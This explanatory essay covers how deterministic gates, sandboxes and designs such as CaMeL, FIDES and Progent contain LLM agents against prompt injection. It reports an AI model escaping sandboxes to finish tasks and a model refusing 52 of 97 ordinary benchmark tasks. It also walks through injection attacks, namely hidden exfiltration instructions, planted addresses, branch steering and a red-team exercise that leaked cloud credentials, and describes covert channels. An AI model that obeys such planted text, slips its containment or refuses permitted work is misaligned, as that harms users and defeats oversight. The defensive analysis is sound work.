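# How far deterministic wrappers can contain increasingly general AI agents

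## What is a deterministic wrapper, and what does it guarantee?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one fragment (a token) at a time, and on its own it can do nothing else. It becomes an agent when other software lets it work through a task in many steps by calling tools, such as a shell for running commands, a browser or an email account. To call a tool, the model writes a structured request that names the tool and the values to pass to it. A conventional program reads the request, carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then continues writing from there.

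Everything an agent does to the outside world passes through ordinary software at some point, and that software can block it. A deterministic wrapper is ordinary software that surrounds a model, limits what it can do, and always makes the same decision given the same input and state. The part that allows or denies each proposed action is the gate, and the rules it applies are its policy.

A second AI model that judges whether each command looks risky is not a deterministic wrapper, however good it is. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the model that approves commands in its coding agent, Claude Code, misses about 17% of "overeager" actions. A deterministic wrapper can also be wrong, but it is wrong the same way every time, and a person can find out where by reading its rules.

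### Instructions and data in one stream

The main reason for putting the limits outside the model is prompt injection, an attack in which someone tries to make an agent act against its user's wishes by hiding instructions in material it will read. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve the candidate for interview. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) describes a more harmful version. A researcher asks an agent to summarise some papers, and one of them contains white text on a white background that tells the agent to read private files and send them out.

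This works because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the document all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Labels such as "system" or "user" are also tokens, and an attacker can type them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes the usual defences as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which engineers fixed by sending the command and the user's values separately. Nobody has an equivalent fix that works inside a language model.

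Bhattarai and Vu state this point as a theorem: if a system decides what counts as a command from the content of the text alone, an attacker could write some text that the system would wrongly treat as a command. They only sketch the proof, and the theorem doesn't establish how hard that text is to find. Measurements give some indication of the difficulty. On a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. Those rates are good for a chatbot but less reassuring for an agent that holds a company's payment credentials and reads email from strangers, who can write as often as they like.

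### One action, from proposal to execution

For example, a customer might tell a shop's refund agent that a lamp arrived broken. Bhattarai and Vu's scheme would handle the request in three phases.

1. **Propose.** The model outputs a request in a fixed format: refund, order 4417, $60.
2. **Decide.** The gate, which contains no language model, checks the request against the policy. Is "refund" on the list of actions? Is the amount a number, and within the limit? Does the order belong to this customer? The gate looks up the order in the shop's own records and ignores whatever the model wrote about it.
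3. **Execute.** If the answer is "allow", a trusted piece of code turns the request into a real call to the payment system, with credentials the model never sees. If the answer is "deny", no money moves, the gate logs the refusal, and the model can propose something else.

Working policies check more than this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives one in Rego, a language for writing access rules. The policy denies requests by default. To pass, a request must use a tool the agent has a right to, and the instruction behind it must come from the system prompt or the principal (the person or firm the agent acts for), not from a retrieved document. The policy also compares the value of the action with the amount the agent may spend on its own, checks any outside destination against an allowlist (a list of permitted destinations), and counts what the session has already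 spent.

The check on where an instruction came from is only as reliable as the label that records its source. Software outside the model has to attach that label, because a model that has read a planted instruction may well pass it on as the user's own. Designs such as CaMeL track these labels for every value the agent handles.

### From adviser to unattended worker

Wrappers differ in how much they let the agent do. The most cautious ones only let the model propose actions, and someone or something else decides and acts. For example, a chatbot drafts a refund letter and a clerk sends it. Less cautious wrappers let the agent act but make it stop for permission. According to Anthropic, Claude Code could at first read files freely but had to ask before it wrote one, ran a command or used the network.

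Anthropic then put the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits which files, networks and programs it can reach. Claude Code could read files and write within its workspace, with the network off by default, and requests for permission fell by 84%. In the least supervised setups, the agent runs unattended and nobody approves individual actions, so only the sandbox, which can be anything from a lightweight container to a full virtual machine, limits what the agent can do.

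The refund gate checks every action, whereas a sandbox's fixed rules apply only at its boundary. They determine which files the agent can see, which addresses it can contact, and what data can leave (egress), so the agent may run ten thousand commands inside the sandbox that no rule inspects. Both wrappers are meant to cap the blast radius, the most damage the agent could do with its access, regardless of what the model writes.

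### The older security ideas underneath

Security engineers worked out most of this half a century ago, for untrusted programs and people. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes what an expert panel thought this would require. The panel assumed a malicious user who already had a legitimate account and could run any program, so keeping intruders out of the building would not stop him. It proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user is allowed to do.

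Anderson attached three requirements:

- **The mechanism must always run.** If some programs can skip it, those programs become part of the security apparatus and need the same scrutiny.
- **It must be tamper-proof.** Otherwise its verdicts are worth nothing.
- **It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.** Without that, nobody can know whether the other two hold. A team of testers who break in have shown that a system is insecure, but a team who fail have shown very little.

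Anderson's example of failure was a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But when a program needed input or output, the operating system handled it on the program's behalf, mostly with that memory check switched off. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have solved the problem, because it had 200,000–300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

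A gate in front of a refund tool can plausibly meet all three requirements. Meeting them is harder when the agent has a shell, because the gate receives a single request, "run this script", and the script may touch thousands of files. Either the gate has to analyze what the script will do, or a layer underneath has to check each file access as it happens. This is a large part of why agents with shells are run in sandboxes.

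Three years after Anderson, Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. They also wanted access to be denied unless a rule grants it, because a mistake in a rule that grants access tends to block someone, who complains, while a mistake in a rule that forbids access tends to let someone through unnoticed.

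*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of least privilege in which a simulated user made an ordinary support request, then pressed the agent to delete some accounts, claiming that a manager had approved it verbally. With every tool available, the agents left the accounts alone and also refused or escalated in 58.3% of 60 runs across six models. When the session gave them only the support role, which had no deletion tool, the figure was 100%. The researchers were testing their own product's design in a simulation, and some of the failures in the first group may reflect the agents' wording rather than deletions. The second result was largely predictable because an agent can't delete accounts without a tool for doing so, and that predictability is the approach's main appeal.

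In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer who must give private data to someone else's program can stop it from leaking the data to the program's owner. Lampson found three kinds of channel. The program can write to storage that the owner later reads. It can encode information in a legitimate output, such as the amount on the bill for the service. Or it can use a covert channel, one not designed for communication, such as varying the computer's speed in a pattern the owner can observe. A program that makes no calls to any other program cannot leak, but Lampson judged that rule "quite impractical". Where blocking every covert channel is too burdensome, he suggested limiting how much information each could carry. An agent that reads private files and sends anything to the outside is in the same position as Lampson's program.

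*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from a company that rented out computer time. The company's compiler (a program that translates code) had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

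No check failed in that story. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the company and the user, and had no way to indicate which one it was using for which file. He proposed using capabilities, tokens that both name a file and carry the permission to use it, so that the user's request could never draw on the company's rights. The NCSC recommends thinking of prompt injection in these terms, with the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The refund agent fits this description because it spends the shop's money based on text that customers write.

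### The Command Gate theorem

Bhattarai and Vu put the guarantee of a gate into formal terms. They define a finite action calculus, F = (A, T, P, σ). Here A is a finite set of action types, T a system of types for their parameters, P a set of policy conditions, and σ the authorisation function:

σ : A × T × Context → {allow, deny}

The context includes such things as the user's identity, the session and any labels on the data. The theorem supposes that σ is deterministic, contains no language model and stands in front of every action. Then no sequence of model outputs, however strange, can bring about an action that is outside A or one for which σ returns "deny". For any action a with parameters p in context c:

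executed(a, p, c) ⇒ a ∈ A and σ(a, p, c) = allow

The argument is that actions happen only through the gate, the gate passes only what σ allows, and the model's text can supply inputs to σ but cannot alter it. Nearly all the difficulty is in meeting the premises, which are close to Anderson's: the gate always runs, nothing the model writes can change it, and its code is correct, which people can verify only if the code is short. Bhattarai and Vu identify five components that have to be correct, including the parser, the policy engine and the code that turns approved requests into real calls.

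The symbols also make it easy to overlook that the model picks a and p. It may pick any permitted action with any permitted values, in any order, any number of times. If the policy allows refunds for "defective items" and the only evidence of a defect is a field the model filled in, σ will still be deterministic, but it won't prevent refunds for items that aren't defective.

The guarantee therefore covers whether an action is authorised, not whether it is a good idea. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that their design does not stop a user with permission to send email from sending a harmful one. They accept that no algorithm can determine in general whether an arbitrary sequence of actions is safe, and they claim only to enforce the rules people specify. Lampson set aside the same problem in 1973. He wrote that a confined program might still do its job badly, and that there seemed to be no general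 technical remedy short of certifying the program. Bad work at least leaves evidence in the output, he noted, whereas a leak usually leaves none.

### What a refund limit limits

Suppose the shop's only rule about money is that no refund may exceed $100. The gate allows a refund only if it is $100 or less, so by the theorem no larger refund will ever go out. But the rule applies to each refund separately and doesn't limit the total, so the agent can pay out $1 million in 10,000 refunds of $100 that all comply.

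The gate can also track S, the sum already paid today, and add a second condition, S + x ≤ 5,000. The day's loss then cannot exceed $5,000, no matter how many calls the agent makes or why it makes them. If nobody checks the accounts for 30 days, the loss can still reach $150,000. The rule limits the daily loss, but limiting the total also requires someone to monitor the accounts.

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi et al., 2026) calls the first situation a cumulative sum violation. In its example, a purchasing agent with limits of $100 per purchase and $250 per day makes three purchases of $90. If the gate checks only single purchases, making that check more accurate doesn't help, because only the $270 total breaks a limit. The remedy is a new rule that tracks the running total. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) likewise adds a rolling ceiling on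 the total to the ceiling on each action for customer-facing agents at banks. Many existing systems have no such rule. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that monitoring agents as they run is the most mature way to enforce rules, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches.

To enforce a daily limit, the gate has to check the total and reserve the money in one indivisible step. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026), a design for agents that pay in digital currency, points to the problem of simultaneous requests. Say the shop has paid out $4,900 and a hundred requests for $100 arrive at once. If the gate checks each request against the total before recording any of them, they all pass, and the day ends at $14,900.

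A wrapper that caps a total also has to keep counting across sessions. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) considers an insurer that charges nothing for refunds of up to $100 in a session. An operator who spreads $1,000 in refunds evenly over ten sessions pays nothing, but would pay $500 if the insurer counted them together. The shop's $5,000 cap would fail the same way if it reset with every conversation.

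Someone must also choose the size of the risk budget. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) tested different budgets on an agent at a simulated refund desk. Budgets of 100 or less kept losses to $13 but let the agent use only a fifth of its possible authority. Budgets of 1,000 or more permitted everything, and losses returned to the baseline. The simulation also penalized wrongly refusing a customer, because otherwise a gate that blocked everything would have scored best.

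Even a well-built cap limits only the quantity in its rule. A cap of $5,000 a day limits refunds paid, which may or may not be most of the harm a refund agent can do. The shop's policy still allows fifty refunds of $100 to fifty fraudsters, a refund sent with an insulting message, or a refund that leads an honest customer to close a large account. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that concentrating on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat can create false confidence in the system as a whole.

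### Users, models and attackers

Anthropic sorts the dangers into three kinds. A user may direct the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness. The model may do harm that no one asked for. Or an outside attacker may compromise the agent, through prompt injection or a conventional attack on the software that runs it. A hard boundary works without anyone having to identify which of these is happening. If a password never enters the sandbox, the agent cannot leak it in any of the three cases, and the shop's $5,000 cap also applies in all of them.

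Rules that depend on who gave an instruction are more fragile. In February 2026, in an authorised exercise, a member of Anthropic's security staff emailed a colleague a routine-looking request to run a prompt in Claude Code. The colleague ran it, and the prompt led the agent to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. A rule accepting only the user's instructions would have allowed it, because the instruction did come from the user. The model's training didn't help either, because nothing about the instruction looked suspicious. Anthropic concluded that only limits on outbound network traffic and on which files the agent could read would have stopped the attack.

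A misbehaving model makes a different premise harder to rely on. The Command Gate theorem covers such a model in principle, because it allows for any output. But Anthropic reports that its models have occasionally escaped a sandbox to finish a task, with no attacker involved, and that more capable models, though they make fewer mistakes, are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Anderson's panel worried about a hostile programmer with a legitimate account. An agent that can find flaws in software has much the same abilities, and it already runs inside the system meant to contain it.

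## How do the strongest designs keep the model from acting on its own?

The refund gate lets the model propose any permitted action, even right after reading a malicious email. The strongest defences against prompt injection prevent this by dividing the work between two models. One model chooses the tools without reading any untrusted text, which is left to a second model that has no tools.

The programmer Simon Willison proposed this division in 2023 and called it the dual LLM pattern. The best-known design based on it is Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison called it the first credible defence he had seen that didn't just add more AI.

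### One request through CaMeL

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he wanted at the last meeting, and says the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name. Anyone who can edit the notes can plant an instruction in them.

CaMeL starts with a privileged model, which sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the user's files or messages. It writes out the whole job as a short program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

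```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes)
title    = ask_quarantined("Which document did he want?", notes)
document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The rest happens without the privileged model:

1. **An interpreter runs the program.** The interpreter is conventional software that works through the lines in order and makes the real tool calls.
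2. **A quarantined model reads the notes.** It has no tools, and it can only return a value in the format the program requested, such as an email address. The interpreter stores that value under the name "address", and the privileged model never sees it.
3. **The interpreter labels every value.** A label records where the value came from and who may read it. Anything derived from the notes inherits their label.
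4. **A policy checks each tool call.** Before the email goes out, a gate applies the rule for that tool, taking into account the labels on the address and the document.

Suppose the email policy requires the recipient to be on the document's list of permitted readers. If no one has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model returns Bob's address, and the system sends the document because Bob is on the list.

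Suppose an attacker has added two lines to the notes, one giving a false address for Bob and one ordering the assistant to forward the user's inbox. The order has no effect, because the program is already written and contains no step that forwards an inbox. The false address is more dangerous, because the quarantined model may well return it as Bob's. Under Willison's original pattern, the assistant would then carry out the right steps but send the document to the attacker. In CaMeL, the interpreter checks the policy before sending and, because the attacker is not a permitted reader, blocks the email or asks the user to approve it.

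Bob's real address and the attacker's have the same source label, since both came from the notes. Only the list of permitted readers distinguishes them, and someone had to draw it up beforehand. If Bob is a new client who isn't on it yet, CaMeL will hold the legitimate email too.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the main guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that only trusted information (the user's request and the tool descriptions) determines which tool calls are possible and in what order. Untrusted data can affect which branch of an "if" statement runs, but it can't add a branch. The model therefore has to follow a program it wrote before any attacker's text could reach it. The values inside the calls still come partly from untrusted text, so CaMeL also needs the labels.

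### How much work still gets done

Researchers have tested most of these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a bank account and a travel-booking service. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases. Each security case combines an ordinary task with an attacker's goal planted in the data the agent will read. Researchers use the benchmark to measure utility (the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes) and the attack success rate.

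Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with its guarantee in force, modestly below the 84% for an undefended system. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing design, reports a much worse result from rerunning CaMeL's released code on the same benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL solved only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the competing design solved 59.

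The rerun used an adapted version of the code, which may explain part of the gap. CaMeL is unusually sensitive to its set-up because the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output without seeing it first. AgentDojo's tool descriptions don't specify the output's format. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the formats to get reasonable scores, as CaMeL's developers had done. Any test that left them out would make CaMeL look worse than it is.

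How much CaMeL lowers task success also depends on the quality of the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL with five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Models that plan better apparently lose less, though a 13-point drop still matters to a business that wants the work done.

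Their security results show that AgentDojo is becoming too easy a test. On a version they adapted for teams of agents, with 949 attacks per model and no defense, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5, which left CaMeL nothing to improve for GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, possibly because it associated the environment with attacks. The researchers warn that the zero for GPT-5.5 may only reflect a fixed set of attacks, since attackers who could adapt in a large public competition found a way through every frontier model tested. CaMeL's advantage for strong models is that its guarantee doesn't depend on which attacks the benchmark contains.

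CaMeL also uses more tokens than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) compared the token use of several defences on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and found that CaMeL's was the highest. The median task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as it did with no defence.

### What gets past CaMeL

The guarantee doesn't cover the content of a permitted action. If the user wants a summary of the meeting notes, a line planted in the notes can make the quarantined model write a false summary, and CaMeL will still send it to the intended recipient. In Bob's case, the attacker could substitute the title of another document that Bob is allowed to read.

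CaMeL also treats whatever the user types as trusted. If a user pastes in a prompt that someone else wrote, as Anthropic's employee did in the February exercise, the privileged model will base its plan on that prompt. Control-flow integrity wouldn't have helped in that case, though a policy on who may read the cloud credentials could still have stopped them from being sent out.

The tracking itself also has faults, two of which Peters-Gill and colleagues take from work by Garby and colleagues. First, the interpreter can miss information revealed by which lines of a program run. For example, a program might set a variable to "yes", then change it to "no" if the notes mention a merger. If they don't, the second step never runs, so the variable can keep its trusted label even though its value reveals something about the notes. The other fault is in how CaMeL retries a failed program. Whether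 a policy blocks a call can depend on private data, so repeated failures can act as a covert channel, in Lampson's sense, that reveals something about that data to an observer.

The policies are also a burden, because somebody has to write a rule for every sensitive tool, decide who may read what, and keep it all up to date. Willison admits that after two decades in application security he still hasn't fully mastered the permission system of Amazon's cloud, and he is nervous about any design that expects ordinary users to think about permissions. The attacker's email gets through if a rule is too loose, but making the rule too strict means the user has to keep approving requests, and Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that tired users may start agreeing to everything.

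### Six patterns for less general agents

CaMeL fixes an entire program in advance. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) places it among six patterns, most of them simpler. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

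| Pattern | What the design fixes in advance | Example | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | A list of actions, whose results never return to the model | A support bot picks between a link to the last order and the password page | Nothing, if it arrives in a result |
| Plan-then-execute | The sequence of tool calls | Read today's calendar, then email it to the boss | Change the text of the email |
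| Map-reduce | The form of answer that each isolated reader may give | One model per file answers whether it is an invoice | Get its own file counted as an invoice |
| Dual LLM | Which model may use tools | The planner handles an address it cannot open | Change the address |
| Code-then-execute | A whole program | CaMeL | Change values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | What stays in the model's input | A bot turns a request for a car quote into a database query, then deletes the request | Affect the query, but not the reply |

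The patterns differ mainly in how much information an agent may receive while it works. An action selector sees no results from its actions, so it is very safe but can do very little. A map-reduce agent receives one yes or no per file. That is enough for collecting invoices, and an attacker who plants a malicious file can at most get it counted as an invoice, which they could also do by writing a fake invoice.

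Beurer-Kellner and colleagues intend these limits to stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees with current kinds of language models, so they ask which useful agents people can build without that generality. Their ten case studies suggest that the options depend heavily on the job. Four patterns suit an assistant that searches and sorts files, but they list only the dual LLM pattern for a software engineering agent, the most open-ended of the ten.

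### FIDES fixes the labels

FIDES, from Microsoft, doesn't require a complete program at the start. The model chooses one step at a time, as in an ordinary agent, and the fixed part is a set of labels and the rules for combining them. This approach is information-flow control, which CaMeL also uses. As Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set it out, every piece of data has an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label that lists its permitted readers. When an agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result takes the stricter label on both counts:

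readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one file, and Bob, Carla and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carla may read a summary of both. Anything that mixes trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. Two policies then provide most of the protection. A consequential action is allowed only if the decision to take it is based on trusted data, and data can be sent only to people who may read it.

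These rules stop an ordinary agent from doing anything important once it has read one email from a stranger, because everything the model writes afterwards counts as untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted data from the model that plans. It puts the email in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, which the planner can pass to a tool without reading the email.

Sometimes the planner has to know what a variable contains. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks the agent to check the latest three emails and create a calendar entry if one of them requests a meeting. The planner asks a quarantined model whether there is such a request, and the software allows only "yes" or "no" as an answer. The planner can safely read that answer because an attacker can't fit a new instruction into one bit. If the answer is "yes", the quarantined model extracts the details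 into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it. The policy has to make an exception for one-bit answers. A stranger can also still get a bogus meeting into the calendar.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo without this yes-or-no feature, which most of the tasks didn't need. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, they counted no real successes against either. The checks reduced the ordinary agent's average utility across the four environments from 84% to 42%, while FIDES reached 50% under the same checks. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead grew from 8 points to 16.

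The perfect security score is partly due to how the team assigned the labels. They marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo targeted it. A company that installs FIDES has no such list of attacks and will have to guess which fields an outsider could write to. FIDES also doesn't hide what an observer could infer from the order of the agent's tool calls, because a rule strict enough to do so would block too much legitimate work.

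### Progent fixes the permitted calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the ordinary agent unchanged and puts a gate in front of its tools. The gate enforces a policy, which is a list of rules that each name a tool and the arguments it may receive, and blocks any call that no rule allows. For example, one rule might permit Slack messages to Alice with any text, and another might permit reading the 20 most recent emails.

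Progent's policy changes during the task. Suppose Alice tells her agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email. At first the agent may only search for that email. The tasks on the list are to summarise her recent emails and send her the summary on Slack, so the agent needs more tools. A language model drafts the new rules. A solver, which is a conventional program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether they permit any call that the old ones did not. Progent applies the new rules at once if they only remove permissions, but someone has to approve the change if they add any.

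One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. When the agent tries to do so, the gate blocks it because no rule permits sending email, and the agent carries on with the summary. Even if the stranger's text leads the model that drafts the rules to allow sending email, the solver will flag the new permission. An agent's permissions can therefore only shrink unless someone agrees to expand them.

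On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and left utility roughly unchanged. In those runs, Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by having the system automatically approve every expansion of the policy. The 1.0% therefore mostly reflects how well a language model drafted the rules, and is weak evidence about the guarantee. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, the rate fell to zero. The reviewer had little to do on these tasks because only 6% of the updates were expansions.

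Progent doesn't track data. Its rule for Slack lets Alice receive any text, so a planted line that falsifies the summary will get through, as will private information she shouldn't have. In exchange, developers can add Progent to an existing agent with little new code and don't have to label anything.

### CaMeL's successors in 2026

Several groups have since tried to extend CaMeL to work it wasn't designed for.

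**Teams of agents.** In many systems, one agent now hands out subtasks to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. They then asked the team to send a summary of some applicants to a colleague on Slack. The coordinating agent's program correctly handled the database text as a value it never looked at, but then inserted that text into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the request as coming from its user and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The data leaked even though all three agents had kept to their own plans.

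The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On the researchers' version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The extra restriction lowered utility on AssetOpsBench by 3.2 points, or by 0.85 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL works only when the agents form a strict hierarchy, and the interpreter still doesn't track information conveyed through a choice. The researchers ran these tests without data policies, so the results concern hijacked plans and don't measure leaks within a legitimate plan.

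An agent that operates a computer by clicking and typing normally looks at the screen before every action, and the screen may show an attacker's text. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model writes a plan without ever seeing the screen, so the plan has to anticipate what might appear. At each step, a quarantined vision model describes the screen, another query checks the description against a prediction such as "a login page is open", and the interpreter picks the matching branch of the plan.

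These plans average 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and fewer than four branches for CaMeL's AgentDojo plans. Roughly half of each plan consists of fallbacks that never run. On tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work, the design retained up to 57% of the performance of an undefended agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. That figure counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, so reaching it in practice would require someone to pick out the successful attempt. On a single attempt, the design retained 28%. It used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, while a version that consulted the planner again at every step, like FIDES, used 29.6 times as many.

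The labels that protect Bob's document are of little use when an agent works by clicking on a screen. A policy can restrict who receives an email, but a click at certain coordinates might close a window or confirm a payment. Foerster and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this by deceiving the vision model so that the agent takes a branch of the plan that suits the attacker, which they call branch steering. In one test, an advertisement that resembled a cookie notice led the agent to the attacker's website. Control-flow integrity held, because the plan already contained the branch the agent took. The researchers tried two defences, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model for its opinion. Attacks got past both, and broader checks also flagged more harmless pages.

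CaMeL checks each call as it happens, so its policies can't easily express rules about the whole plan, such as what the agent must do later. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team whose agent must always resolve or escalate an incident ticket before it finishes. The agent would break this rule by omitting a call, so no single call violates it.

CaMeLoT takes the program that the privileged model wrote and converts it into a map of every path the program could take. It then uses a model checker, a tool for proving statements about such maps, to test rules like these:

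- always (ticket open ⇒ eventually ticket closed)
- always (computer isolated ⇒ team approved the isolation)

If some path breaks a rule, the checker returns that path as a counterexample, and the privileged model rewrites the program. All this happens before any tool runs, so a plan that would have failed at its last step leaves no half-finished work to undo. CaMeLoT doesn't calculate how often a loop will repeat and assumes it could stop or continue at any point, so it may reject safe plans. It also needs a complete plan to inspect, which FIDES and Progent never produce.

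All versions of CaMeL depend on planning ahead, and most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues saw on ordinary tasks came from committing to a plan too early.

### Gates that raised the success rate

Unlike the results so far, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found a case where security improved without reducing utility. They used the airline section of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers and has to follow a written policy. The tools don't enforce that policy, so if the agent tries to cancel a non-refundable booking, the tool cancels it and reports success.

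With gpt-4o-mini, a cheap model, 78% of the failures were of this silent kind, in which the database ended up wrong although no tool had returned an error. The researchers then put four small gates in front of the tools to block ineligible cancellations, baggage changes that broke the allowance rules, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent hadn't read. Like the refund gate, each one checked proposed calls against the company's own records and, when it rejected a call, returned the reason to the agent.

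Adding the gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. A repeat with 750 new runs on the same tasks gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, as the share of tasks it completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. With a much stronger model, gpt-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat that test, and the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points.

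The gates help because a forbidden cancellation ruins the task, while an agent that is blocked and learns why can still try to complete it correctly. The gains were concentrated in the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something, and in those success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation. Agents with the gate got it right in all 16 runs, and agents without it at most once, because the gate used the database record instead of the customer's story.

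Nearly all the benefit came from the cancellation gate, which made 161 rejections, all of them correct. The baggage gate was just as deterministic, but only 2 of its 42 rejections were correct. The researchers also tried gates on the benchmark's retail section, where the tools already refuse forbidden actions. The success rate there fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with the gates. That drop could be chance, and a bug in one gate explained most of it.

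Reddy and colleagues had the airline's policy when they wrote their gates, and they tested them on a single set of tasks. They didn't check whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well, or how much of the gain came from the gates' explanations. The gates also fail open, so if a gate crashes, the action goes ahead. That is reasonable for catching an honest agent's mistakes, but Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the opposite, and an attacker who could crash a gate would get past it.

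A gate can raise utility when the action it blocks would have made the task fail anyway. The gate works here partly because the airline's rules refer to facts in a database, such as the fare class or whether the passenger has already flown. A gate that only checks such facts could not decide whether a bereaved customer deserves an exception.

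## What happens when a task cannot be planned in advance?

An airline can write rules in advance for which bookings its customers may cancel. CaMeL also requires its privileged model to write out the whole task before any part of the system reads a web page or an email. This is feasible for sending Bob a document, but much harder for an open-ended task, where the agent discovers the necessary steps as it works, because the next legitimate step often comes from the same untrusted text that might carry an attack.

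### "Please log in first"

Say a user asks an agent to buy a particular kettle from an online shop. The agent puts the kettle in the basket and opens the checkout page, which says "Please log in first". After the agent logs in, the next page says that the shop has emailed a one-time code, so the agent opens the inbox, copies the code into the page and pays. The user mentioned neither the log-in nor the code. The agent learned of both from web pages, and CaMeL doesn't let web pages add steps to a plan.

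The checkout page also carries an advertisement, in space that anyone can buy. It too says "Please log in first", but its link leads to a site that collects passwords. The two instructions have the same wording and differ only in who wrote them and where the password would go. In *AgentDyn*, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that most instructions an agent finds in outside material are harmless and useful. They add that the same sentence deserves more trust in a site's official controls than in a customer review. A gate that refuses every instruction from a page would stop the agent from buying the kettle, while one that lets the agent follow them all would let the advertiser get the password.

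Researchers call the first mistake over-defence, the blocking of legitimate actions by a security measure.

A plan-first design can handle the log-in if the planner included a branch for it in advance, such as "if the checkout page requires a log-in, log in to this shop." Because the branch specifies the shop, the advertisement could at worst make the agent log in to that shop at the wrong moment.

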